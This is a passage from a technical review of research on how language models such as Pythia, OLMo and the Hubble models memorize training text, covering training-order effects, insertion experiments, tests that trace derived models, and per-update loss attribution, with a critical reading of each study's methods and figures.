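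The recency effect in Pythia is partly a product of how EleutherAI trained the models. Lesci and colleagues took their final measurement at step 95,000, two thirds of the way through the learning-rate schedule, when updates were still fairly large. With a different schedule, the strongest traces could come from sequences seen at another point in training.

### Correlating likelihood with training order

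Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether a finished model gives higher likelihoods to sequences it trained on later. They took a random sample of training sequences and computed the Spearman correlation between the sequences' training positions and their log-likelihoods. This correlation compares ranks, so a positive value means that later sequences tend to rank higher in likelihood. The test doesn't require estimating how the model would have behaved if it had been trained differently.

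To calculate the p-value, a researcher randomly reassigns the training positions many times and recalculates the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of these reassignments with a correlation at least as high as the real one. EleutherAI shuffled its data before training, so for a model unrelated to the Pythia run, the correlation should tend to be no higher with the real order than with a random one. The test is therefore valid whatever the data contains, and it needs no validation set.

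Very small p-values would take an impossible number of shuffles, so Kuditipudi and colleagues used a standard formula that gives nearly the same answer. For a correlation r across n sequences, they calculate:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

A correlation of 0.01 across 10,000 sequences gives t = 1, which chance produces about one time in six. Across a million sequences, the same correlation gives t = 10 and a p-value of roughly 10⁻²³. In both cases, position explains only r², or one ten-thousandth, of the variation in the ranks. The p-value measures only the evidence that an effect exists, so the size of the effect has to be judged from the correlation.

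Most of the variation in likelihood comes from the text itself. For example, a software license is far easier to predict than a poem. Kuditipudi and colleagues removed much of this variation by subtracting the log-likelihood under a reference model that had not trained on the data in the same order. They tried this with the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B model and 20 million tokens of its training text. Without a reference model, the test did not detect an effect of order (p = 0.21). The p-value fell to 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and to 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the standard Pythia 6.9B, which trained on much the same text in a different order.

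The table gives results for three standard Pythia models and for OLMo 2 7B, an open model trained on several trillion tokens. The correlations are approximate, calculated here from the p-values and sample sizes.

| Model | Sequences tested | p-value | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 100,000 | 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.03 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁴² | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.09 |
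| OLMo 2 7B | 1,000,000 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.008 |

Across the models tested, the correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at the top of this range, position explains about 1% of the variation that remains after subtracting the reference model, which is too little to tell when a model trained on a particular sequence. Six models that had trained on neither of the Pythia data orders, including OLMo models and Llama 3 8B, served as a check, and none had a p-value below 0.1.

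Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of training text at least 70,000 steps after the model saw it. They took text from the first 70,000 steps of the deduplicated 6.9B model's training, tested the checkpoint at step 140,000, and got a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

Training order was still detectable at step 140,000, when all of that text was at least 70,000 steps old, far beyond the point where Lesci and colleagues found that the average trace levels off. The groups therefore had not all settled at the same level. Either the traces keep fading too slowly to detect in the smaller panel, or text from later in training settles at a higher level. The second explanation is plausible because the learning rate falls during training.

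Traces of the order in which a model first saw its training data remain after a second pass through the data in shuffled order. The original OLMo 7B still showed the order of its first epoch after another 544 billion tokens of training, as did its successor, OLMo 1.7 7B, after another 2.3 trillion. When Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a tiny model on children's stories for ten epochs, the finished model showed traces of the order of many, but not all, earlier epochs. They call this "palimpsestic" memorization, after parchments on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new.

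### Tracing derived models

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed the test to show whether one model derives from another. If a developer suspects that a competitor is offering a fine-tuned version of the developer's open model as an original product, the developer can measure the likelihoods that the suspect model gives to the training sequences and correlate them with the order in which the original model was trained on them. The test needs no hidden markers in the model and remains useful after its method is published.

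The test worked on most of the fine-tuned models. The exceptions in the Pythia family were all derived from 1.4B models. Three of these had p-values above 10⁻⁵, and their loss on ordinary training text was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from. Fine-tuning had hidden their origin but had also made them much worse at predicting general text.

Commercial services often return text without probabilities. A developer can then give the model the start of a training sequence and check whether the next token it generates matches the sequence. A single attempt per sequence gives a very crude estimate of a probability, but 3 million sequences were enough to link OLMo 7B to its training data, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

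The hardest case is when the developer has only text found online and cannot query the model that wrote it. Kuditipudi and colleagues counted how many short token sequences in the text matched each part of Pythia's training data, because they expected models to repeat phrases from recent data more often. This method needed at least several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another method repeats the last part of the original training run several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more likely under the original model than under the retrained ones. For a very small model, 320 tokens were enough, but repeating even 1% of a large training run takes a lot of compute.

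### Reconciling the results

The later results are consistent with Biderman and colleagues' count, because average log-likelihood can change while the number of exact reproductions stays almost the same. In the invented example above, training raised a sequence's log-likelihood by 20. If that increase is spread evenly over 2,048 tokens, each correct token becomes about 1% more likely. A change that small alters the output of greedy decoding only where the top two tokens are almost tied, so very few sequences would start or stop passing the 32-token test.

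Lesci and colleagues also tried coarser measures than log-likelihood. In the 410M model, token accuracy mostly failed to detect the immediate effect of training, but the average rank of the correct token detected it, as log-likelihood did. They suggest that differences in measures and statistical methods explain why their conclusion differs from the Pythia paper's.

*Position*, whose first author also led the Pythia paper, describes these studies as a success for the scientific method, in which an initial null result led to better methods that confirmed the original hypothesis. This description fits the prediction better than the reasoning behind it. Biderman and colleagues expected text seen late in training to keep its original form because the model had less time to rework it. Lesci and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the updates and to later text overwriting earlier text.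 Neither the Lesci study nor the correlation test examines how a model's internal representations of a text change during training.

It is also unclear how much training order affects the number of sequences that Pythia reproduces exactly. The quantile plot cannot rule out a moderate trend, and the likelihood studies do not measure one. This could be checked directly by counting the entries in EleutherAI's published lists of memorized sequences that come from each tenth of the run, separately for text with one copy and text with many.

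### Placing sensitive data early

The evidence favors placing sensitive text early in training if a developer must use it. In Pythia, early text leaves weaker traces in the finished model. In the controlled runs in *Hubble*, finished 1B models showed no memorization of test passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training. They memorized more when the passages appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

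These effects are much larger than the correlations in Pythia would suggest, probably because the experiment repeated some passages as many as 256 times within its chosen period. Ordinary training shuffles the data, which spreads out the copies and keeps most text from being concentrated at the end. The risk is greatest in the final phase of modern training runs, where developers often place small collections of chosen data. A private document in such a collection would be at greater risk of being memorized than the same document in the general data, unless the learning rate was too low for the model to learn much from it.

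Early placement has limits, since a second epoch would repeat the text even if the developer moved every copy. The controlled runs also used only 1B models, and larger models retain more. Developers should check the result with a measure more sensitive than exact reproduction, such as loss. In the 8B *Hubble* model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss showed that the model had learned from Wikipedia passages with four copies, while exact reproduction showed no difference below 16 copies.

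The order in which Pythia saw early text remains detectable after tens of thousands of further steps, so the text still influences the weights even when no prompt extracts it. A developer who has promised to remove someone's data therefore cannot keep that promise by placing the data early in training.

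## Adding sequences to training to test cause and effect

The text that Pythia memorizes differs from other text in several ways at once. A software license, for example, has thousands of copies, uses standard wording and appears throughout training. When a model reproduces the license, researchers cannot tell how much each property contributed. Comparing it with rarer text helps little, because rare text is usually less predictable too. To separate the causes, researchers have to choose a text, decide when and how often a model trains on it, and compare that model with one that never trained on it.

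Pythia's saved checkpoints let researchers run such experiments without training a model from scratch. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training from several checkpoints with their own sequences inserted into the data.

### Branching from a checkpoint

The researchers trained a treatment copy and a control copy of each checkpoint with the same settings and the same Pile text, except that at regular intervals they replaced an original sequence in the treatment copy's data with an inserted one. If only the treatment copy can reproduce a passage, the insertions are the cause.

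Huang and colleagues used the deduplicated 160M, 2.8B and 6.9B models. Their main experiments start from the checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 and continue training on the data from steps 80,000 to 82,000, which was new to all of these checkpoints except, probably, one. The evidence suggests that the 2.8B model was trained on the original Pile. If so, its checkpoint at step 80,000 had already been trained on about half of that text. The comparison is still valid because both copies of the model receive the same data and the inserted passages are new to both.

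The inserted text had to be absent from the Pile, which ends in 2020. The researchers collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from later Wikipedia articles, BBC news, scientific papers, novels and code, some of it in new programming languages such as Mojo. They checked that no passage shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They also made a copy of each passage with its tokens in random order, to see how models memorize text without grammar or meaning.

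To measure memorization, they prompted the model with every run of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from a passage and generated 64 more tokens by greedy decoding. They recorded the length of the longest exact match that any prompt produced.

### How much repetition a model needs

Huang and colleagues first estimated how often memorized text occurs in the deduplicated Pile, so that they could choose realistic insertion rates. They took a 16-token span from each of 2,500 sequences that the 6.9B model had memorized and 2,500 that it had not, then counted how often these spans appeared in about 10 million training sequences. The last column below converts the frequencies into occurrences over a full Pythia training run of 146.4 million sequences.

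| Model | Median frequency of memorized text | Occurrences in a full run |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 1 in 25,000 training sequences | about 5,900 |
| 2.8B | 1 in 100,000 | about 1,500 |
| 6.9B | 1 in 111,000 | about 1,300 |

These counts are probably too high for whole passages, because a 16-token phrase can also occur in other contexts. Many memorized sequences are much rarer than the median. For the 6.9B model, 94% of memorized sequences occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 29 times in a full run.

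In the main experiments, each passage appeared once every 10,000 or 50,000 sequences. The researchers tested the 160M model after 40 occurrences and the 2.8B model after 20. By then, the larger model could reproduce longer stretches than the smaller one. When passages appeared once every 10,000 sequences, the 160M model starting from step 80,000 learned to reproduce about 50 tokens in a row on average.

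A few dozen closely spaced exposures can therefore be enough, even for a small model. The experiments do not establish a minimum number of copies because they covered only a few combinations of size, spacing and count.

### Apparent memorization after one exposure

The remaining 6% of the sequences memorized by the 6.9B model, about 150, seemed to be memorized after very few exposures. Huang and colleagues read through them and found four kinds of text:

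| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Code that reuses a name given in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A Bible verse that has other copies with different punctuation |
| Induction | 17% | Rows of numbers that count upward |
| Composition | 8% | A list of medical abbreviations, each followed by its full name |

The model may well have memorized the variations from near-copies that an exact search misses. It can complete much of the other text from patterns. Stanford AI Lab's blog post about the research, *What is verbatim memorization?*, gives an example from a list of liver enzymes. Pythia 6.9B reproduced a continuation that occurs only once in the training data, but an earlier checkpoint that had not yet trained on that text reproduced it too.

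To test single exposures, the researchers also inserted a passage into one batch at step 80,000, trained the 2.8B and 6.9B models for 200 updates and measured memorization every 10 updates. They repeated this with 16 passages and their shuffled versions. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9B model reproduced only about 12 tokens at its peak, 25 to 100 updates after the exposure. Both models reproduced about 5 tokens of the shuffled passages, regardless of batch size.

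Ordinary training would probably produce even less memorization than this test did. Pythia's batches contain about 73 times as many tokens as the largest batch in the test, so a single passage has less influence on the update. The test also used a higher learning rate than the models had at step 80,000, and it started the optimizer without its running averages, which makes the first updates unusually large. The result is strong evidence that models of this size don't memorize arbitrary passages exactly after one exposure, but it isn't strong evidence about much larger models.

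*Guess or Recall?* provides indirect support. Its neural networks, which used only Pythia's attention patterns as input, misclassified a third of recollected sequences, most often as reconstruction. This suggests that recollection has no attention mechanism of its own. Those few exposures may still have had an effect, since the model could have stored something that its attention patterns do not reveal.

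### Why later checkpoints memorize more

For both the 160M and 2.8B models, later checkpoints learned to reproduce longer stretches of the inserted passages. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate and initial optimizer state for every checkpoint of a given size, so neither can explain the difference. They argue that later checkpoints reproduce more because a better language model already predicts much of a new passage and has less left to store.

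Shuffled passages test this explanation because knowledge of grammar and meaning does little to help predict them. Under an alternative theory, unusual text should be easier to memorize because rare token combinations can act as labels for recalling what follows. With one insertion per 50,000 sequences, models memorized shuffled passages less well than the originals, except for the 2.8B model from step 10,000. The gap narrowed when insertions were more frequent, especially for the 160M model.

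Later checkpoints were also better at memorizing shuffled passages, so their advantage cannot come only from being better at predicting ordinary prose. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may also learn a general way to store arbitrary strings, perhaps from web addresses and identification numbers in the training data. This matters for privacy because passwords and account numbers are more like shuffled text than prose.

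Lesci and colleagues found that training on a sequence had the strongest immediate effect early in Pythia's run. This could be consistent with the results of the insertion experiments, because they hold the learning rate constant, whereas it falls during ordinary training. As the rate falls, a model could become better at memorizing even though each update changes it less.

The experiments also cannot settle *Position*'s claim that models absorb text best 10% to 20% of the way through training, because none of the three checkpoints (at 0.7%, 7% and 56% of the run) falls in that range.

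### Swapping internal states

Huang and colleagues then examined how a model recalls a passage it has memorized. They used interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. If the output changes, it depended on the part they replaced.

They began with swaps inside the model trained on the inserted passages. At one prompt token and one layer, they replaced the model's vector with the one it computes for random Pile text. They repeated this across all prompt tokens and layers and recorded how often the model still produced the memorized token. If p is the share of swaps at a location that leave the memorized token unchanged, its dependence on the prompt is:

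dependence = 1 − the lowest p at any location

The paper prints "max" instead of the lowest value, but this must be a mistake, because it also states that the first token after the prompt always scores 1.

One example is the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which Pythia 6.9B has memorized. It introduces Mr and Mrs Dursley and ends with "thank you very much". According to Stanford AI Lab, "thank" depends on the vector for "Dursley" in a middle layer, while "much" depends only on "thank" and "very". Changing the house number in the prompt to ten doesn't stop the model from completing the sentence, but changing the surname to Kingsley does.

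In 50 inserted sequences, the share of tokens that depended on the prompt fell as the continuation went on. Most of the tokens that depended on the prompt used vectors from the middle layers, which represent features more abstract than the exact words. The researchers found no single vector that held a whole passage. Memorized sequences in the 6.9B model showed similar patterns.

The researchers also transferred states from the treatment model to the control model, which had never trained on the passages. They analyzed about 2,000 tokens from 120 sequences that the 160M treatment model had memorized. Without any transfer, the control model predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly, so general language ability was enough to predict them. The share is probably higher for ordinary prose, since the sample included shuffled passages.

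For the other 75%, transferring the vectors from the last layer made the control model produce the next memorized token 85% of the time. The two models' internal states are therefore largely compatible. However, no single-layer transfer reliably produced more than one or two memorized tokens, and such transfers almost never produced four.

The researchers also tested whether the control model's own layers could do the work of the treatment model's layers. For an MLP layer, they compared three success rates:

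- p_none: they transfer the other states at that layer, but the control model's MLP uses its own input.
- p_in: they also transfer the MLP's input, and the control model's MLP processes it.
- p_out: they transfer the treatment model's MLP output instead.

The share of the MLP's effect that the control model can reproduce is:

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Suppose the three rates are 10%, 34% and 50%. Transferring the output raises the rate by 40 percentage points, and transferring only the input raises it by 24, so R is 24/40, or 0.6. The control model's MLP then produces 60% of the effect, even though its weights were never trained on the passage.

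R was above 50% for most MLP and attention layers, but about 30% for two MLP layers and two attention layers in the lower part of the network. Those four layers probably store more information specific to the passages. The transferred inputs come from the treatment model and may already carry memorized information from its earlier layers, so the result doesn't establish *Position*'s claim that over half of successful interventions rely only on general language components. The 50% is not a share of memorized tokens, unlike the 25% that the control model predicts by itself.

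Another experiment supports the idea that memorization depends partly on general ability. Huang and colleagues froze the attention weights of the 160M model at step 80,000 and trained only its MLPs. When a passage was inserted every 10,000 sequences, the model memorized about 40 tokens on average, or 80% as many as when all the weights could change. When a passage was inserted every 50,000 sequences, the model could not memorize it. Existing attention patterns can therefore support memorization, but only when repetition is frequent. The overlap between memorization and ordinary language processing may also explain why the unlearning methods the researchers tested often left memorized text recoverable or damaged the model.

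### The limits of continued training

Continuing from a checkpoint only approximates ordinary training. Huang and colleagues trained a new optimizer on a million sequences to approximate EleutherAI's original optimizer states, which they did not use. They tried this with data from near step 0 and near step 79,000, and later checkpoints memorized more in both cases.

They also fixed the learning rate at its value for step 80,000. Higher rates increased memorization at every checkpoint, so the measured lengths depend on this choice, even if the ranking of checkpoints does not.

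To fit training on one GPU, the experiments used sequences of 256 tokens, with batches of 128 sequences for the 160M model and 40 for the 2.8B model. An inserted passage therefore made up 1/128 or 1/40 of a batch, compared with 1/8,192 for a passage of the same length in ordinary Pythia training, which probably strengthens the effect of each exposure. But smaller batches also mean more updates between exposures, and each update could overwrite some of what the model learned from the passage. The number of repetitions needed in these experiments may therefore differ from the number needed in a full training run.

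The runs were also too short to measure lasting memorization. Forty insertions, one per 50,000 sequences, take about 500 million tokens of training, but the average trace of a sequence in Pythia takes roughly a hundred times as long to level off. A model that reproduces a passage soon after the last insertion might forget it by the end of training.

### Training from scratch: the Hubble models

The models in *Hubble* avoid these problems because the insertions are part of complete training runs. The main set has eight models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each combination has a standard model and a "perturbed" one that also trained on inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts.

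The researchers randomly assigned most texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so texts with many copies are no simpler, on average, than texts with few. They removed 7,540 documents that matched the insertions to keep the number of copies accurate. They placed each text between two ordinary documents and never split it across training sequences. Together, the insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller training set.

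This precision takes a lot of compute. The whole project took about 200,000 GPU-hours, whereas continuing to train Pythia 2.8B on a million short sequences took about 16 hours on one GPU.

The table gives the AUC of a membership inference attack that used loss to distinguish inserted biographies from biographies with zero copies. All three models were trained on 500 billion tokens. The standard model was trained on none of the biographies, so its scores show how much the results vary by chance.

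| Copies | 1B perturbed | 8B perturbed | 8B standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.486 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.516 |

As in the Pythia experiments, memorization increases with repetition, and the larger model memorizes text after fewer copies. But with the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every test. *Hubble* concludes that developers can reduce memorization by diluting sensitive text in a larger training set.

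The frequencies also fit those in Pythia fairly well. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens began to reproduce Wikipedia passages exactly at 16 copies, or about one per 3 million training sequences. In Pythia 6.9B, 94% of the memorized text appears at least once per 5 million sequences. The comparison is rough because the models, texts and counting methods differ.

Training on a text once can still affect a model, even if the model can't reproduce the text. Perturbed models trained on 100 billion tokens answered some kinds of test questions more accurately after training on those questions once. Choosing or recalling a short answer requires far less stored information than reproducing 32 tokens, so this is consistent with the Pythia results. A developer therefore can't rule out all influence from a document just because it appeared too few times for the model to reproduce it.

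*Hubble* also shows that models can store facts without their exact wording. Given the rest of a biography, an 8B model trained on paraphrased biographies picked out a missing personal detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. However, training on paraphrased versions of a multiple-choice test did not help models answer the original questions.

Even random assignment can fail if the texts overlap. On one inserted language test, perturbed models scored above 50% on questions with zero copies, while standard models scored near zero. The researchers found that questions with different numbers of copies shared the same opening sentence, so the perturbed models had been trained on part of the zero-copy questions. They concluded that this test could not be used to study dilution.

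*Train Once, Answer All* tested removal instead of insertion by retraining OLMo 2 1B without the exact copies of 1,000 sequences that the original model had memorized by step 90,000. Choosing sequences after training can bias the comparison. The share of these sequences that could be extracted from the original model was highest at step 90,000, the checkpoint used to select them, so comparing the two models only at that step could exaggerate the effect of removal.

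*Hubble*, like the Pythia insertion experiments, found that models memorize text more when they see it later in training, but the reasons are partly different. In six 1B models, *Hubble* confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. A model that sees text late is more capable and has less time to forget it, but its learning rate is also lower. The final results combine all three effects, whereas Huang and colleagues held the learning rate constant and tested for memorization soon after the insertions.

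*Apertus* (2025), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, hints at the opposite pattern. The models seemed to memorize book passages inserted during the first 9 trillion tokens more strongly than those inserted during the next 3 trillion. But they were trained with Goldfish loss, which excludes some tokens from the training objective to prevent exact memorization, and overall they reproduced the passages only at the baseline level. The result is weak evidence against a recency effect in ordinary training, though it suggests the effect may depend on the training objective.

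## Tracing memorization through individual training updates

The insertion experiments show that repeated exposure causes memorization, but they test a model only after many updates, so they cannot show how much one update strengthens memorization of a passage or how much the next batch weakens it. Eichin and colleagues estimated both by calculating how each part of a training update changes the model's loss on a chosen sequence. They conclude that most memorization forms early in training, and that highly duplicated text needs its many copies to stay memorized because other training data keeps overwriting it. The calculation is sound, but the evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it appears.

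### Splitting a change in loss

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. One training step s moves the model's weights from θₛ to θₛ₊₁, which changes the loss ℓ(θ; x) on a sequence x. The method aims to divide this change among the things that moved the weights.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, but this slope changes as the weights move. Suppose a model has a single weight w, its loss is w², and a step moves w from 3 to 2. The loss falls by 5, from 9 to 4. The slope at the start is 6, which would predict a fall of 6. The average slope along the way is 5, which gives the right answer. The method therefore uses the average gradient along the straight line between the old and new weights, written Φ:

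ℓ(θₛ₊₁; x) − ℓ(θₛ; x) = Φ · (θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)

The dot means that each weight's average slope is multiplied by that weight's change, and the results are added up.

The next step is to split the change in the weights. AdamW, the optimizer, subtracts one term for each sequence z in the batch, one for momentum and one for weight decay:

u_z = [α(1 − β₁)c / (1 − β₁ˢ⁺¹)] × ∇ℓ(θₛ; z) / (√v + ε)

u_momentum = [αβ₁ / (1 − β₁ˢ⁺¹)] × m / (√v + ε)

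u_decay = αλθₛ

Here α is the learning rate, ∇ℓ(θₛ; z) is the gradient for sequence z, m is a running average of past gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. β₁ sets how slowly m changes, λ is the strength of weight decay, c shrinks unusually large batch gradients, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor 1 − β₁ˢ⁺¹ corrects for m starting at zero.

Putting these terms into the first equation gives:

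change in loss on x = −(sum of Φ · u_z over the batch) − Φ · u_momentum − Φ · u_decay

Each contribution is the product of three factors:

−Φ · u = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

‖Φ‖ is sensitivity, or how much the loss on x changes when the weights change. ‖u‖ is the size of that part of the update. The cosine is alignment, which ranges from −1 to 1. Positive alignment lowers the loss on x, negative alignment raises it, and zero alignment leaves it unchanged.

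Here is an example with invented numbers, for a model with two weights and Φ = (3, 4):

| Part of the update | u | Sensitivity | Size | Alignment | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of x | (0.010, 0) | 5 | 0.010 | 0.60 | −0.030 |
| Other text | (0, −0.005) | 5 | 0.005 | −0.80 | +0.020 |
| Weight decay | (−0.001, 0.001) | 5 | 0.0014 | 0.14 | −0.001 |

The loss falls by 0.011 in total. The copy of x alone would have lowered it by 0.030, but the other text cancels about two thirds of that. Summing the products over a single layer's weights gives that layer's contribution.

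In practice, a program averages the gradient at 100 points along the line. In the *ExPLAIND* paper, Eichin and colleagues used this method to rebuild the outputs of three small trained networks and reproduced every classification decision. With 10 points instead of 100, the method reproduced only 75% of a small transformer's decisions. For EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, the contributions matched the simulated changes in loss with an average error of less than 0.01%.

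Despite this accuracy, a contribution can differ from the effect of leaving a sequence out, because removing a sequence would also change v and c, which affect every other sequence's term. In tests on two image datasets, the scores predicted how a network would change if trained on different data about as well as an older method, TracIn, and slightly less well than another, TRAK, though none of the methods did well. The scores were better at identifying important weights. A small image network kept most of its accuracy when it retained only the top-scoring ones.

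### Approximating Pythia's updates

Applying the formula to all of Pythia's training would require the weights after each of the 143,000 steps. Eichin and colleagues instead took 33 checkpoints between steps 0 and 130,000 and simulated one update from each, using 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data.

They also inserted the sequences they wanted to study into the simulated batch. *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) had already used this technique to study how text in two languages affects a model learning to translate. The technique estimates the effect of one more occurrence of a sequence at a given checkpoint, whether or not the model has already trained on that sequence. The calculation does not use the sequence's real occurrences.

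The simulated updates leave out momentum because, according to the paper, Pythia's checkpoints come without optimizer states. This omission is large because β₁ is 0.9, which gives the current batch a weight of only 0.1 in each update and the average of earlier gradients a weight of 0.9. A sequence therefore has about a tenth of its effect in the first update and the rest in later ones. In EuroLLM, the effect of momentum on the loss kept switching between positive and negative, so it is hard to guess how leaving it out changes the results. However, EleutherAI offers many of Pythia's optimizer states, so researchers could check.

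The formula also uses v, which Eichin and colleagues estimated from the gradients of 256 other sequences. If a weight's gradient has mean μ and variance σ² across sequences, the expected square of its average over a batch of B sequences is μ² + σ²/B. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences, so squaring the average over only 256 would make the σ²/B term four times too large. They therefore estimated μ² and σ² separately and set B to 1,024.

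They put the resulting error in the update at about 4% if the noise is normally distributed. By the same formula, the average Adam actually uses, which covers about 20 batches, would fluctuate by about 16%, so the estimate seems good enough. But it assumes that gradients barely change over 20 updates, which is least likely at the start of training.

The simulated updates consistently lowered the loss on both memorized and control sequences. This check shows that they point in a sensible direction, but not that they match the original updates.

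The paper also describes the text at the end of the training data as unseen by every checkpoint but the last. This cannot be right for the deduplicated models it used, because their training ran into a second epoch. The mistake probably matters little for the simulated batches, since a single earlier exposure has little lasting effect.

### How memorized text differs

For each model, Eichin and colleagues analyzed the first 64 tokens of 128 sequences, 32 from each of the recited, recollected, duplicated control and ordinary control groups. They covered six model sizes from 160M to 6.9B and left out the 12B model because of the cost.

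Results from two of these models are doubtful. The 160M model's list of memorized sequences has anomalies, and the 2.8B model probably trained on the original Pile, which may contain many more copies of a sequence that appears five times in the deduplicated data. Most of the detailed results come from the 1B model, which has neither problem.

Sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all four groups, although recited sequences had the highest sensitivity and the smallest updates. The groups differed more in alignment. Self-alignment compares a sequence with the part of the update that sequence produces. The table shows typical values for the 1B model after early training.

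| Group | Self-alignment | Alignment with other training text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and falling until the end |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Both control groups | About 0.18 | Near zero |

According to Eichin and colleagues, the tendency to move toward a memorized solution is more than twice as strong for recited sequences as for unmemorized ones, but their values give a ratio of about 1.7 to 2.2.

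The definition of self-alignment nearly guarantees that it is positive. In a small update, Φ nearly equals the sequence's own gradient, and the update is that gradient with every entry divided by a positive number, √v + ε. Training on a sequence therefore lowers its loss whether or not the model ever memorizes it.

Self-alignment depends on how much the division changes the gradient's direction. For a gradient of (3, 4), dividing both entries by the same number gives an alignment of 1, while dividing them by 0.1 and 10 gives 0.61. Self-alignment is high when a sequence mainly affects weights whose usual gradients are similar in size, so a high value could reflect the kind of text as well as how well the model has stored it.

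From step 256 onward, updates from other training text tend to raise the loss on recited sequences, as does weight decay. The same updates have almost no net effect on recollected sequences. Eichin and colleagues conclude that a model needs many copies of recited text to offset these repeated increases in loss. Recollected text stays memorized with few copies because, on average, other updates move the weights in directions that do not affect it.

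Cause and effect could also run the other way. Repetition can push the loss on a text far below what general knowledge of English would produce, and many later updates would then undo some of that gain. A text with only a few copies may have a smaller gain to undo. The duplicated control sequences fit this account. Other text barely affects them, and although they have more than five copies, they have no memorized wording to overwrite.

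Near-copies may also protect recollected text, since training on other versions of a legal or biblical passage could refresh the model's memory of it. Researchers could test these explanations with an insertion experiment, training one copy of a model on a new passage 5 times and another copy 500 times, then comparing how training on other text affects each copy's memory of the passage.

The overwriting was weaker in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly favored memorized text on average. This could explain why *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models forget less. That study also found that larger models memorize faster, but Eichin and colleagues dispute this finding.

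### Early differences and the data order

In the 1B model, the average loss on recited sequences had separated from the loss on the control groups by step 256. The loss on recollected sequences had done so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences, almost twice the share for control sequences.

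Scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, leveled off at about the same time. Eichin and colleagues infer that memorization develops alongside basic grammar, and that later training mostly refines and maintains what the model has already stored.

Pythia's data order offers a test of this claim, because a model cannot memorize a text from copies it has not yet reached. If n copies fall at random steps in the run, the chance that the model has trained on at least one by step c is:

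1 − (1 − c / 143,000)ⁿ

| Copies in the run | By step 256 | By step 1,000 | By step 10,000 | By step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 30% | 53% |
| 50 | 9% | 30% | 97% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 83% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Recollected sequences have at most five copies in the training data. Even if all 32 in the sample had five, we would expect the model to have trained on only about one of them by step 1,000. Yet the group's average loss had already separated from that of the controls. For nearly all of these sequences, the difference could not have come from training on an exact copy. Probably the texts were easier to predict from the start, or the model had trained on near-copies of them.

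Early memorization is more plausible for recited text, some of which has thousands of copies. But a text with seven copies also counts as recited, and the chance that at least one of them had appeared in training by step 256 is only about 1.3%.

These figures assume that the copies were counted over the whole training run. If they were counted over a single pass through the deduplicated Pile, a text with five copies would have a 41% chance of appearing by step 10,000 and a 1.3% chance by step 256. On Hugging Face, usvsnsp's *generation-num-duplicates* lists 146 million counts for the deduplicated data, one for each training sequence in the run. This suggests that the copies were counted over the whole run and that the lower figures are right.

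Eichin and colleagues filtered the text and grouped it by number of copies, but they did not match the groups for predictability, and the appendices describe no other control for it. They also did not look up when each sequence first appeared.

The paper's classifier gives another reason to suspect that the memorized sequences were easy text. It distinguished them from control sequences with 67% to 69% accuracy up to step 256, when the model had trained on less than 0.2% of the data.

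Pythia's training records allow a better test. Researchers could find the first occurrence of each sequence and compare the model's loss on it at the checkpoints before and after. The loss would already be low beforehand for text that is easy to predict, but would fall only afterward for text the model had to memorize.

Earlier evidence also suggests that easy text is part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues found that a checkpoint could reproduce some apparently memorized text before training on it. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) tracked models over several passes through their data and concluded that recognizing patterns drives memorization.

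Exact reproduction develops later than token accuracy. Halfway through training, the 1B model could reproduce almost half of the memorized sample word for word, which means much of the rest became extractable in the second half. The sample also makes early memories look more stable than they are, because it includes only sequences that the finished model had memorized and leaves out text that the model learned early and then forgot.

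Studies that follow memorization during training have mixed results. Leybzon and Kervadec, in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, found the highest memorization rates early in training and at the very end. Examples memorized early were more likely to stay memorized, which partly supports Eichin and colleagues. But *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports a strong recency bias in OLMo-2 13B, which is hard to explain if late training only preserves what the model memorized earlier.

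### Predicting memorization at step 10,000

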